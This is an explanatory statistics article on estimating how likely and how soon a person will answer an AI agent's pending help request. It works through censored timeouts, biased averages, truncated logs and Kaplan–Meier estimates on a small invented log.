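# Estimating the chance that a human will answer, from a record of requests that often timed out

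## What the agent needs to know and what its record contains

AI agents working for people regularly reach a step that they cannot or should not take alone. A coding agent may need to know a preference that nobody wrote down, or a purchasing agent may need permission to spend. The agent then sends a help request, which is a question or approval request that stays pending until a person answers it, the agent withdraws it, or the agent stops waiting. Some answers take seconds, some take days, and some never come. The agent needs to forecast the wait to decide what to do in the meantime, and the obvious source of data is its own log of earlier requests. The statistical study of such waiting times is called survival analysis because much of the field grew out of data on how long patients live.

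Suppose an agent asked a manager ten minutes ago to approve a payment and has had no answer. The payment can wait another twenty minutes, so the agent has to estimate how likely the manager is to answer in that time. Its log contains many earlier requests to the same manager, but the agent gave up on a good share of them after ten minutes. Those requests don't show whether the manager would have answered between minutes ten and thirty, which is the period the agent now has to forecast.

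### The quantities to estimate

The response time, T, is the time from when the agent sends a request to when the person answers it, even if the agent has stopped waiting by then. If the person never answers, T is infinite. The timeout is the moment the agent stops waiting, and C is the number of minutes from sending the request to the timeout.

The survival curve gives the probability that a request is still unanswered t minutes after the agent sent it:

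S(t) = P(T > t)

The curve starts at 1 and can only fall, but it need not reach zero. If one request in ten never gets an answer, the curve levels off at 0.1. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), an analysis of replies among AI agents on a social network, separates the two things such a curve combines: whether a direct reply comes at all, and how fast it comes when it does.

The waiting agent needs the conditional chance of an answer, which is the chance of an answer within the next s minutes after t minutes of silence:

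P(T ≤ t + s | T > t) = [S(t) − S(t + s)] / S(t) = 1 − S(t + s)/S(t)

If a request is still unanswered at minute t, the chance of an answer by minute t + s is the fraction of past requests unanswered at minute t that were answered by then. If 60 of every 100 requests like the payment approval are unanswered after ten minutes and 45 after thirty, then 15 are answered in between. An agent that has waited ten minutes therefore has a 15 in 60, or 25%, chance of an answer in the next twenty. If it used 55%, the chance of an answer within half an hour of sending, it would be ignoring the ten minutes of silence it has already observed.

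The answer rate, which textbooks call the hazard, is the chance per minute of an answer now, given that none has come so far. Formally it is the limit, for a very short interval Δ, of the conditional chance divided by the length of the interval:

h(t) = lim P(T ≤ t + Δ | T > t) / Δ = −S′(t)/S(t)

The curve and the rate contain the same information, since S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du). The conditional chance of an answer is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the answer rate added up over the coming s minutes. In the example, the fall from 100 to 60 in the first ten minutes corresponds to an average rate of about 5% per minute, and the fall from 60 to 45 over the next twenty minutes corresponds to about 1.4% per minute. We would expect this decline if some people answer promptly and others are away from their desks, because the longer the silence, the more likely it is that the agent has reached someone who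 is away.

### What one request leaves behind

For each request the agent sees whichever comes first, the answer or the timeout. If the response time is 5 minutes and the agent was ready to wait 10, the log shows 5. If the response time is 25 minutes and the agent was ready to wait 10, the log shows 10. A single record therefore consists of a number of minutes, Y, and a mark, δ, for how the wait ended:

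Y = min(T, C), with δ = 1 if T ≤ C (the agent saw the answer) and δ = 0 if T > C (it timed out)

A response time with δ = 0 is right-censored, which means the agent knows only that it exceeds Y. The true value may be eleven minutes, the next morning, or never. Right-censoring also applies when time is counted in steps. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), the event is the first step at which a language-model agent makes a claim that ends its episode, and an agent that reaches step 20 without making one is right-censored at 20. The hazard at a given step is the probability of a claim at that step among agents that have not yet made one.

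The following log of twelve requests is invented, and small enough to check any calculation by hand. All times are in minutes.

| Minutes observed (Y) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer seen (δ) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the twelve requests received answers, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 15, 20 and 45 minutes. The agent timed out on the other five, three at 10 minutes, one at 30 and one at 60. Eight requests were still unanswered after 10 minutes, which is the situation the agent with the payment is in. The agent gave up on three of those eight at that point, so it observed what happened next for only five.

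Timed-out requests are still evidence about the response time T. An answer at minute 5 means that T was 5, and a timeout at minute 10 means that T was more than 10. In the likelihood, the function statisticians use to fit a model to data, an answer at minute y contributes h(y)·S(y) and a timeout at minute y contributes S(y). This holds as long as the length of the timeout is independent of how soon the answer would have come.

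### Where the problem arises

The Electric Elves, an early system that had to plan around slow human answers, was a set of software assistants that ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used from June to December 2000. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one user. It told colleagues whether the user would make a meeting, moved meetings, ordered lunch, and sometimes asked the user what to do. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that in the first version, once Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a fixed five-minute timeout, after which Friday decided for itself. Soon afterwards, one user's assistant reached the timeout and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

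Their replacement centres on a probability distribution over each person's response time. In their notation, the plan H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits at most five minutes, and then decides for itself. How well that plan works depends on how often people respond within five minutes, which varied enormously with the way Friday asked. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a dialog box on the user's workstation, an hour for a message to a Palm handheld, and about two days for a question about whether the user would like to give a research talk. They assumed a constant answer rate, so S(t) = exp(−t/m), where m is the average response time. Under this assumption, a five-minute wait is long enough to get answers to 63% of the dialog boxes and 8% of the handheld messages.

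A constant answer rate is convenient, but it implies that silence does not change the chance of an answer. After ten minutes without a response at the workstation, the chance of an answer within the next twenty minutes is still 98%, the same as when the dialog box first appeared. Most people would by then suspect that the user had gone to lunch. The Elves partly avoided this problem by tracking where users were and changing the expected response time when they moved. Scerri and colleagues show that if the answer rate stays constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate, an agent that has handed a decision to a person should leave it there indefinitely, because its prospects never get worse. An agent that estimates only an average response time and assumes a constant rate has in effect decided in advance that silence is not bad news.

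The same assumption appears in very recent work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person. Each agent can search old records for a missing fact, get on with other parts of its task, or put a question to the person, who answers at most one question per period. In each period the person is available with a fixed chance a, independently of every other period. For the question that the person will take next, the chance of still having no answer after k periods is (1 − a)^k, and the chance of an answer within the next m periods is

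1 − (1 − a)^(k+m) / (1 − a)^k = 1 − (1 − a)^m

The result does not depend on k. With periods of five minutes and a = 0.25, the expected wait is 1/a = 4 periods, or twenty minutes, and the chance of an answer within the next twenty minutes is 68%. Both figures are the same whether the human has been silent for ten minutes or ten hours. A second question in the queue waits another 1/a periods on average.

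This simplification is reasonable for Wang and colleagues' purpose of working out who should ask what and when, but they acknowledge that it ignores how people tend to check in for a session, answer several questions and stay around for a while. If the manager behaves this way, a long silence lowers the chance of an answer soon, and a reply to another question a minute ago raises it. A model with one fixed a can't represent either effect.

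Their model also takes the availability a as known. They tested the effect of a wrong value in simulations of 144 sets of four tasks. With correct inputs, their policy's cost was on average 0.10% above that of the best possible policy. When the policy assumed an availability 0.2 too low, the excess averaged 0.74% and reached 10.26% in the worst case. A simpler policy that ignores how agents delay one another did better under this error (0.53% on average, 5.79% at worst). In these simulations, then, a poor estimate of availability added little cost on average, but it could add much more for an individual set of tasks. The simulated person still had a constant chance of being available in every period, as the model assumes, so the test does not cover an error in the shape of the curve.

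### What to log

Two columns, minutes and mark, are the minimum. The other fields below cost almost nothing to store and are mostly impossible to reconstruct later.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time of sending | Starts the clock |
| Channel and time of delivery | Separates slow people from slow or broken channels |
| Time of reading, if the channel reports it | Separates a person who has not seen the request from one who is thinking about it |
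| Time of any acknowledgement | Changes the forecast without ending the wait |
| Time and content of the answer | Stops the clock |
| Timeout planned at sending, and actual timeout | A difference between the two shows that the agent changed its plan during the wait |
| Person asked, and person who answered | Allows separate forecasts for each responder |
| Urgency, as stated to the person | Allows separate forecasts for urgent and routine requests |
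| Time of each reminder | An answer at minute 20 may owe something to a reminder at minute 18 |
| Late answers, and how long the agent could have received one | Can replace a censored value by an exact one |
| Time and reason of any withdrawal | Keeps withdrawn requests apart from timeouts |
| Number of other requests pending with the same person | Shows how much competition the request had |

Several of these fields address difficulties that came up in the planning work. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent which asks by email may not know whether the user has read the message, which is why the record has a field for reading. They also note that giving one user many decisions lowers the chance of a prompt response to any of them. If the log omitted the number of pending requests, the agent would attribute that slowness to the person. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent withdraws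 its question if it finds the fact in the records first. The wait then ends for a reason unrelated to the agent's patience, and that information is lost if the log records a "timeout".

Suppose that the person behind one of the three ten-minute timeouts in the log replied at minute 25. The agent should change that entry to an answer at 25, but it may also need to update the other two. If their channel stayed open for the rest of the day and nothing came, the agent has observed several hours of silence on each, and both entries should be right-censored at the time the channel closed. Updating only the answered request would make people look faster than they are. Late answers and continued silence are harder to interpret if the agent announced that it had stopped waiting, because the person then had less reason to reply.

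The agent should also create the row when it sends the request. If it waits until the request closes, the log will omit every pending request, and those are disproportionately the slow ones. Statisticians call this right truncation. It is worse than censoring, which still records the request and a lower bound on its response time.

### When the clock starts and what stops it

The response time T, as defined above, starts at sending. It could also start at delivery or reading, and the choice can change the numbers greatly. If an agent sends an email at 18:00, and the manager opens it at 9:00 the next morning and replies at 9:04, the response took 904 minutes from sending and 4 minutes from reading. The second figure fairly describes the manager's diligence, but it is of little use to an agent still waiting at 18:10, which would first have to forecast when the manager will read the email. Sending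 is the only starting point the agent always knows, and measuring from it covers the whole wait. If the channel reports when a message is read, the agent can use that to update its forecast while the request is pending.

Customer service systems differ on what ends the wait. In Botpress' *Measure HITL Response Time*, a guide for chatbots that hand conversations to human staff, the clock starts when a user requests a human and stops when the system assigns one, which can happen before anyone has replied. In the help desk Plain, only a reply from a human team member can meet the target for first response time. If an AI agent replies and then parks the conversation, the timer ends as "cancelled" rather than "achieved". Botpress' data would therefore give a survival curve for assignment, while Plain's could give one for human replies, with cancelled timers as a separate kind of ending.

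An agent that needs a decision is still waiting after "I'll look at this later" or an out-of-office message, so its log should record both as acknowledgements. A refusal counts as an answer to an approval request, since the agent can act on it just as well as on a yes. It is less clear what counts as an answer to a request for practical help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) had a robot in a virtual office ask 140 participants to lead it to a room, 1,260 times in all. People responded to 54.7% of the requests. They led the robot to the right place in 29.3% of cases, clicked "can't help" in 21.3%, and helped wrongly or by mistake in 4.1%. They ignored the other 45.3%. A robot that only needs to know when it can turn to someone else should count every response. One that must reach the room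 should count only correct help, and treat "can't help" as an event that ended the request before help came.

### What others have estimated

As of October 2026, no published study seems to estimate the conditional chance of an answer from an agent's own log, including timeouts. The relevant work is spread over robotics, customer service and education, so such a study may well exist. Several projects estimate something close to it. Microsoft's presence forecasts, for instance, predict when a person will be reachable. In *Modeling Student Response Times*, Benotti, Bhaskaran and colleagues model how long a student takes to respond to a tutor's question, partly to help the tutor decide when to prompt again.

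The closest related work is from robotics. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011), a robot learns each person's availability from its own requests for help as it works. Availability means the probability that a request gets any answer before the robot stops waiting. In a simulation with two people whose true availabilities were 70% and 40%, the robot's estimates after 5,000 runs were 67% and 41%. A timeout counts as "no observation", and its length does not enter the calculation. The estimate therefore depends on how long the robot waits. The same person would score lower with a robot that waited thirty seconds than with one that waited five minutes, and neither score could be converted into the other. Rosenthal and colleagues also describe an attribution error. Because the robot is unsure where it is, it is unsure whom it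 has asked, so it counts a silence partly against everyone it might have asked. An agent that logs which responder it asked avoids this error.

Nanavati and colleagues' model takes in more of the circumstances. It predicts help from how busy the person is, how often the robot has asked lately, and a personal level of helpfulness that the robot infers from past encounters. The outcome is still yes or no, without a waiting time. A prompt from Robin Lab at the University of Texas is cruder. It has a language model estimate the chance of help from a dialogue. In one worked example, a robot has made two requests and got no real answer to either. The first counts as zero and the second, whose outcome is uncertain, as one half, which gives 0.5 out of 2, or 25%. The estimate doesn't take into account how long the robot waited for either answer.

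## Why simple averages of past waits mislead

An agent that wants a quick forecast will probably start by averaging its past waits. In the invented log of twelve requests, the seven waits that ended in an answer average 98/7 = 14.0 minutes. If the agent treats each timeout as if the answer had come at that moment, all twelve waits average 218/12 = 18.2 minutes. It can also ignore the minutes and count the answers, which gives 7 out of 12, or 58%. All three figures are biased, and a longer log with the same timeouts would make the agent more confident in them without removing the bias.

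### What each summary leaves out

The answered-only mean of 14.0 minutes omits the five requests that timed out, which are not a random sample. Every timeout in the log is longer than 5 minutes, so an answer that takes 5 minutes is always counted, but one that takes 50 minutes is counted only if the agent waited unusually long. The mean is too low because it leaves out slow answers.

The all-waits mean of 18.2 minutes includes the five requests, but with values that the agent knows are too small. The true mean of the twelve response times is therefore above 18.2 minutes, and it is infinite if even one request never gets an answer.

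The mean of the answered requests and the mean that counts timeouts as complete waits both lie below the true mean, so the agent can't use them as lower and upper bounds. The answered-only mean isn't always the lower of the two. *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (2022) has an example with four people whose true average survival is 5.775. Counting the cut-off observations as complete gives 4.6, and dropping them gives 5.05.

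Using the median instead of the mean doesn't remove the problem. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 waits with a true median of 25 and cut off roughly 31% of them at random times. When they dropped the cut-off waits, the median of the rest was 22.1. The upper quartile, which matters more to an agent that has already waited a while, was 30.4 instead of 35.4.

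The share of people who answered misleads in a different way, by making an eventual answer look less likely than it is. Seven of the 12 people (58%) answered before the timeout, but any of the other five might have answered later, so the true share could be anything from 58% to 100%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each timed-out request for as long as the agent watched it, gives an 80% chance of an answer within an hour. The 58% also doesn't correspond to any single waiting time, because it mixes requests that the agent watched for ten minutes with one that it watched for an hour. The share answered within a given time is a fair estimate only if the agent was prepared to wait that long on every request. In this log, the longest such time is ten minutes, by which point 4 of the 12 people had answered.

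The agent with the pending payment needs the chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30, and a simple average can be too high or too low. If the agent counts only answered requests, three were still open after ten minutes and two of those got an answer by minute 30, which gives an estimate of 67%. If it counts all eight requests that were still open and treats every timeout as a failure, the estimate is 2 out of 8, or 25%. Of the five requests it kept watching after minute ten, two got an answer by minute 30, or 40%.

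### How large the error can be

The size of the bias is easiest to work out for a constant answer rate, the assumption that Scerri and colleagues made for the Electric Elves. Suppose the true mean response time is m and the agent always times out after c minutes. The average of the answers it sees is

E[T | T ≤ c] = ∫₀ᶜ t · (1/m) · e^(−t/m) dt / (1 − e^(−c/m))

Integration by parts turns the numerator into m(1 − e^(−c/m)) − c·e^(−c/m). Dividing by the denominator gives

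E[T | T ≤ c] = m − c/(e^(c/m) − 1)

The term after the minus sign is the bias. If people take 60 minutes on average to answer and the agent waits 30 minutes, the average wait for its answered requests is 13.8 minutes. If the agent waits only 10 minutes, that average falls to 4.9 minutes.

These averages depend little on how fast people are. When c is short compared with m, the formula is close to c/2 − c²/(12m), and the first term is half the timeout. Within a short window, answers arrive almost evenly between the start and the cut-off, so their average falls near the middle whoever is answering. With a ten-minute timeout, answered requests average 4.86 minutes for someone who needs one hour on average and 4.99 minutes for someone who needs ten hours, a difference of less than eight seconds.

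The two people differ in how often they answer in time. If c is the ten-minute cutoff and m is a person's true mean wait, the chance of an answer before the cutoff is 1 − e^(−c/m), which is 15% for the one-hour colleague and under 2% for the ten-hour one. The answered-only mean discards this information. The all-waits mean retains some of it, since its expected value is m(1 − e^(−c/m)), or 9.2 minutes for the one-hour colleague. Dividing that by the 15% gives back 60 minutes. To apply the same correction to a log, divide all waiting minutes by the number of answers, which for the twelve requests gives 218/7, or about 31 minutes. The correction is exact only if the answer rate is constant.

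### A timeout that keeps shrinking

A biased average does more damage when the agent uses it to decide how long to wait. Suppose the agent reasons that it shouldn't wait longer than people usually take, so after each batch of requests it sets its timeout to the average wait for the requests that were answered. People still answer at a constant rate, taking 60 minutes on average, and the agent's first timeout is 60 minutes.

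| Batch | Timeout (minutes) | Answered in time | Mean wait of answered requests (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63% | 25.1 |
| 2 | 25.1 | 34% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 18% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 9% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2% | 0.7 |

By the sixth batch the agent gives up after less than a minute and a half and misses 98% of the answers, even though the people it asks haven't changed. If the agent keeps the older batches in its average, the timeout falls more slowly, but it still falls.

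Adding a safety margin may not help. When early answers are more common than late ones, the mean wait among answered requests is less than half the timeout, so resetting the timeout to twice that mean still shortens it. Using a high percentile also shortens it, because the log contains no answers later than the timeout. With a 60-minute timeout, the 95th percentile of the answered waits is 55 minutes. Repeatedly resetting the timeout to three times the mean does make it settle in this example, at about 129 minutes. The agent then receives 88% of the answers but still underestimates the average wait, at 43 minutes.

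Airlines have run into a similar feedback loop. They hold back some seats for late, full-fare customers and use past full-fare sales to decide how many. If cheap tickets are available, some of those customers buy them instead, full-fare sales drop, and the airline holds back fewer seats on the next flight. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, simulated a 100-seat flight on which the best choice was to hold back 95 seats. Without updates, the airline's faulty model would have held back 70. With updates from observed sales, the number started at 100 and fell to the worst possible value in all ten plotted runs. The cause is slightly different, since the airline's problem comes from customers who switch tickets and can arise even with complete sales figures. But in both cases, each decision shapes the data used for the next one,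 so learning from more data makes the policy worse.

A minimum timeout would keep the agent's timeout from collapsing. TCP, the protocol behind much internet traffic, also sets a timeout from earlier waits and resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives in time. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, 2011) requires a large minimum so that the sender doesn't resend packets needlessly. Even with a minimum, the agent's average would still be wrong. Recording late answers addresses the cause, because the agent's data then include waits longer than its timeout.

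### Logs that contain only answers

The twelve-request log at least has a row for every timeout. If a log gains a row only when an answer arrives, it omits the timeouts and is right-truncated.

Epidemiologists run into both problems when they estimate delays such as the time from infection to first symptoms. A delay is right-censored if investigators know about the infection but stop following the person before symptoms appear. It is right-truncated if they learn of infected people only through their symptoms, because the data then omit anyone with a recent infection and a long delay. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, point out that excluding right-censored cases in effect truncates the data and makes the mean delay too short. An agent that computes the answered-only mean makes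 the same mistake, because it discards timeouts that it recorded correctly.

If the timeouts were left out, the twelve-request log would have seven rows, each with an answer. An agent that had sent seven requests and received seven answers could have an identical log. No calculation from the log can distinguish the two cases, so a truncated log contains no information about how often people fail to answer.

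In *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014) worked out what can be estimated from databases that contain only patients who have already had a reaction to a drug. Without assuming a shape for the distribution of delays, they could estimate only the distribution among delays shorter than the longest observation period. With an assumed shape, they could go further by dividing the probability of each recorded delay by the probability that the delay was short enough to get into the database.

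Correcting for truncation can change the estimate a lot. Leroy and colleagues ran simulations with a constant rate, spreading the observation periods evenly up to a maximum long enough for 80% of reactions to appear. Ignoring the truncation gave a rate about two and a half times the true one, which made the average delay look less than half its true length. The corrected estimate was almost unbiased. But when the maximum covered only a quarter of the delays and the database held 100 cases, the corrected rate was still around 50% too high. For 64 real cases of lymphoma after treatment with a group of anti-inflammatory drugs, the corrected and uncorrected average delays differed by at least 58 weeks under each of the three curve shapes the researchers assumed.

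The effect is not always so large. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) noted in *Challenges in control of Covid-19* that none of the published delay estimates in their collection corrected for both truncation and the rapid growth in cases. Their own estimates corrected for both and were consistent with the earlier ones.

An agent is often better placed than an epidemiologist because it can check its outbox. If the messages it sent are still there with their times, it can rebuild the missing rows and mark each unanswered request as censored at the moment the agent stopped watching, which makes the log an ordinary censored dataset.

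### Waits in real coding sessions

Data from coding agents show how long the slow answers can be. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collects the logs that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep by default. The logs come from the researchers' own daily work and cover 43 developers and 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. The published version leaves out what people wrote but keeps the time of every event. Users gave an average of 9.2 instructions per session. After handling an instruction, the agent sits idle until the user's next message, and this idle gap is the closest thing in the data to a response time.

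The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers 8,058 sessions up to 24 July 2026. Half of the recorded gaps last less than about 86 seconds and 90% less than about 15 minutes, but 1% last more than 11 hours, and in the longest case the user came back after 31 days. According to the site, gaps of more than an hour make up only about 4 to 5% of all gaps but account for roughly 90% of all idle time. The mean gap is about 40 minutes. Even a perfectly measured mean would be a poor forecast, because nine in ten replies come in less than half that time.

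These long gaps are in the data because the coding agents leave a session open for as long as the user takes. An agent that gave up after an hour would still see about 95% of the replies, but their average wait would be around four minutes, a tenth of the true mean (a rough calculation from the website's figures). Counting each longer gap as exactly one hour still understates the average. Zhu and colleagues did this deliberately to learn which pauses matter for keeping a session in fast memory, and it reduced the average time per session spent waiting for the user from 7.6 hours to 1.2.

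The gaps are also truncated, because the project measures a gap only when the next message arrives and so never records the silence after the last reply in a session. With 9.2 instructions per session, these missing silences make up about one gap in nine. At least half of all sessions contain only one instruction and contribute no gaps.

Leaving out one gap in nine has a large effect on the forecast for an agent that is already waiting. Between 70 and 80% of the recorded gaps end within five minutes and about 95% within an hour, so after five minutes of silence, the chance of a message by the end of the hour appears to be about 82%. Counting the missing gaps as silences of more than an hour lowers that chance to between 50 and 60%, because they make up roughly a third of the gaps still open after five minutes, though only a ninth of the total.

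Neither figure is the chance that a developer will answer a help request. Many of the gaps are presumably missing because the user got what they wanted and had no reason to write again. A next message may also be a new task rather than a reply, and the project counts every user message, including two in a row. Some real help requests are not among the gaps. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and Zhu and colleagues count the minutes it can take as time spent running a tool. They suspect that Codex's tool times also include waits for permission to run a command.

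The website's comparison of the two products is also unreliable, because its captions conflict. One caption gives a median gap of 59 seconds for Codex and 120 seconds for Claude Code, which would make Codex users faster. According to the next caption, Codex users are slower throughout, with 70% of gaps ending within five minutes, compared with 80% for Claude Code. An agent that needed a separate starting estimate for each product would have to recompute the figures from the published timestamps.

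## The Kaplan–Meier estimate, step by step

If the log has a row for every request, including those that timed out, the agent can estimate the whole survival curve without assuming a shape for it. It splits the wait into short steps, estimates the chance that a pending request stays unanswered through each step, and multiplies these chances. The estimate for each step uses only the requests the agent was still watching at that point.

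In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), Kaplan and Meier developed the method for studies such as those of patients after an operation or vacuum tubes on test, where researchers stop observing some cases before the patient dies or the tube fails. They trace the idea to a 1912 paper by Böhmer that later writers had overlooked.

### The formula and the risk set

Let t₁, t₂, … be the waiting times at which the log shows an answer, in increasing order. At time tⱼ there are dⱼ answers, and the risk set contains rⱼ requests, which are those still pending and under observation just before tⱼ. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the survival curve is

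Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/rⱼ), taking the product over all tⱼ ≤ t

The hat distinguishes the estimate from the true curve S(t).

A request that timed out at minute 10 belongs in the risk set at minutes 2, 3, 5 and 8, because the agent would have seen an answer at any of those times. It should be left out at minute 15, when the agent would have missed an answer, because including it could only add to the denominator and make the estimated chance of an answer too low. Leaving it out assumes that after minute 10 it would have been answered at the same rate as the requests the agent kept watching, which is reasonable if the length of a timeout is unrelated to when the answer would have come.

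For the invented log of twelve requests, the calculation runs as follows.

| Minute | Event | Risk set just before | Factor | Ŝ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Answer | 12 | 11/12 | 0.917 |
| 3 | Answer | 11 | 10/11 | 0.833 |
| 5 | Answer | 10 | 9/10 | 0.750 |
| 8 | Answer | 9 | 8/9 | 0.667 |
| 10 | Three timeouts | 8 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 15 | Answer | 5 | 4/5 | 0.533 |
| 20 | Answer | 4 | 3/4 | 0.400 |
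| 30 | Timeout | 3 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 45 | Answer | 2 | 1/2 | 0.200 |
| 60 | Timeout | 1 | 1 | 0.200 |

No request has timed out by minute 8, so the estimate at that point is the share of requests still unanswered, 8 out of 12. The three timeouts at minute 10 don't move the curve, but they shrink the risk set from eight to five, so each later answer lowers the curve by more. The first four answers lower it by 0.083 each, those at minutes 15 and 20 by 0.133 each, and the one at minute 45 by 0.2.

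Ørnulf Borgan, in the encyclopedia entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator*, describes another way to get the same numbers, which he credits to Efron. Every request starts with a weight of 1/12. At each timeout, the agent divides that request's weight equally among the requests with longer recorded times. The three timeouts at minute 10 free a total weight of 0.25, so each of the five later requests gains 0.05 and now weighs 0.133. The timeout at minute 30 frees 0.133, which raises the last two requests to 0.2 each. The single answer at minute 45 therefore has 2.4 times its starting weight.

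In a log that rounds to whole minutes, one request's answer and another's timeout will often fall in the same minute. Kaplan and Meier count the answer first, which keeps the timed-out request in the risk set for that answer. An agent may also take over pending requests, for example after a restart. A request it takes over 12 minutes into the wait should join the risk set at minute 12, not minute 0, because the agent could not have taken it over if a human had answered earlier.

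A developer can test an implementation on the eight-item example in the original paper. Four items die at 0.8, 3.1, 5.4 and 9.2 months, and observation of the other four ends at 1.0, 2.7, 7.0 and 12.1 months. The curve should step down to 7/8, 7/10, 21/40 and 21/80.

### What short waits add to a long forecast

The agent could avoid the multiplication by keeping only the requests for which it had planned to wait at least thirty minutes, and counting how many of those got an answer in that time. Kaplan and Meier call this the reduced-sample estimate. To use it, the agent needs to know the planned timeout of every request, even the answered ones, because it has to exclude quick answers to requests it would have given up on before thirty minutes.

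Their example shows what the shorter observations contribute. A test starts with 100 items, of which 70 die in the first year and 15 in the second. A year after the start, another 1,000 items join, and 750 of them die before the test ends twelve months later. The reduced sample contains only the first 100 items and puts the chance of surviving two years at 15/100, or 0.150. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses all 1,100 items for the first year and the 30 survivors of the first batch for the second:

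(280/1,100) × (15/30) = 0.127

An analyst who drops the 250 items still alive when their single year of testing ended would get 15/850, or 0.018. This estimate is about seven times too small, and the mistake is the same as averaging only the answered requests.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is usually slightly more precise than the reduced-sample estimate, and it doesn't require knowing when answered requests would have timed out. But the reduced-sample estimate is unbiased even in small samples, so an agent can safely average it over many small logs. Kaplan and Meier warn against doing this with their estimate. An agent that has four requests to each of twenty people and wants one curve for the whole group should pool the eighty requests and compute the curve once, rather than average twenty separate curves.

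### Reading forecasts off the curve

The median response time is the first time the curve reaches 0.5 or less. In the log this is minute 20, where the curve drops from 0.533 to 0.400. The chance of an answer within an hour is 1 − Ŝ(60) = 80%, compared with the 58% the agent gets by counting answers.

For the payment approval, the chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30 is

1 − Ŝ(30)/Ŝ(10) = 1 − 0.400/0.667 = 40%

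All the factors up to minute 10 cancel, which leaves 1 − (4/5) × (3/4). This matches the simple count from the five requests the agent kept watching after minute 10. If the payment could wait another fifty minutes, counting would no longer work, because one of the five timed out at minute 30. The curve still gives an estimate of 1 − 0.200/0.667 = 70%.

The mean is harder. The mean response time equals the area under the full survival curve, but the log's curve stops at its longest timeout, 60 minutes, with a fifth of requests unanswered. If all of those got an answer at minute 61, the mean would be 27.4 minutes. If each took a full day, it would be about five hours. The agent can instead estimate the capped mean, which is the area up to a chosen limit L:

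E[min(T, L)] = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt

With L = 60, the agent multiplies the height of each step by its width:

2 × 1 + 1 × 0.917 + 2 × 0.833 + 3 × 0.750 + 7 × 0.667 + 5 × 0.533 + 25 × 0.400 + 15 × 0.200 = 27.2 minutes

The agent would wait 27.2 minutes on average if it always gave up after an hour. Kaplan and Meier recommend reporting this average together with the share of cases that outlast the limit, here 20%. Without that share, a reader could easily mistake the average for the typical time to an answer.

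Medical researchers face the same limit. Borgan uses data on 138 men with liver cirrhosis who received a placebo, 88 of whom died during the study. The median survival was 4.27 years, but no patient was followed for more than 13 years, so he could not estimate the overall mean. He reports instead that patients lived an average of 4.73 years out of the first ten.

### How uncertain each forecast is

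The usual standard error comes from Greenwood's formula:

Var(Ŝ(t)) ≈ Ŝ(t)² × Σ dⱼ/[rⱼ(rⱼ − dⱼ)], summing over all tⱼ ≤ t

At minute 20 of the log, this gives

0.4² × (1/132 + 1/110 + 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/20 + 1/12) = 0.16 × 0.175 = 0.028

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.17. The four answers before minute 10 contribute 0.042 to the sum of 0.175, and the two later answers contribute 0.133, because each came from a much smaller risk set. Kaplan and Meier convert the variance into an effective sample size, the number of fully observed requests that would give the same precision. For this log of twelve requests, dividing Ŝ(1 − Ŝ) by the variance gives an effective sample size of 8.6 at minute 20 and 5.9 at minute 45.

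At minute 45 the standard error is 0.16, slightly smaller than at minute 20, which makes the end of the curve look more reliable than it is. The curve is only at 0.20 there, so the error is about four fifths of the estimate. The last step depends on two requests. If the person who answered at minute 45 had stayed silent and the agent had waited the full hour, the curve would end at 0.4, and the estimated chance of an answer within an hour would be 60% instead of 80%. If the last timed-out request had been answered at minute 59, that chance would be estimated at 100%.

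The textbook 95% interval takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At minute 45 it runs from −12% to 52%, and a negative probability is meaningless. The log-minus-log interval avoids this. It applies the plus or minus to ln(−ln Ŝ), which can take any value, and then converts the two ends back to probabilities:

Ŝ(t)^exp(±1.96 · σ̂/(Ŝ(t) ln Ŝ(t))), where σ̂ is Greenwood's standard error

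Both ends always lie between 0 and 1, and according to Borgan the interval works well even in quite small samples.

To get an interval for the payment forecast, the agent includes only answers after minute 10 in both the product and Greenwood's sum. This gives a 0.6 chance that the request stays unanswered until minute 30, with a standard error of 0.22.

| Quantity | Estimate | Plain 95% interval | Log-minus-log 95% interval |
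|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no answer by minute 20 | 40% | 7% to 73% | 11% to 69% |
| Chance of no answer by minute 45 | 20% | −12% to 52% | 1% to 55% |
| Chance of an answer by minute 30, after 10 minutes of silence | 40% | −3% to 83% | 12% to 87% |

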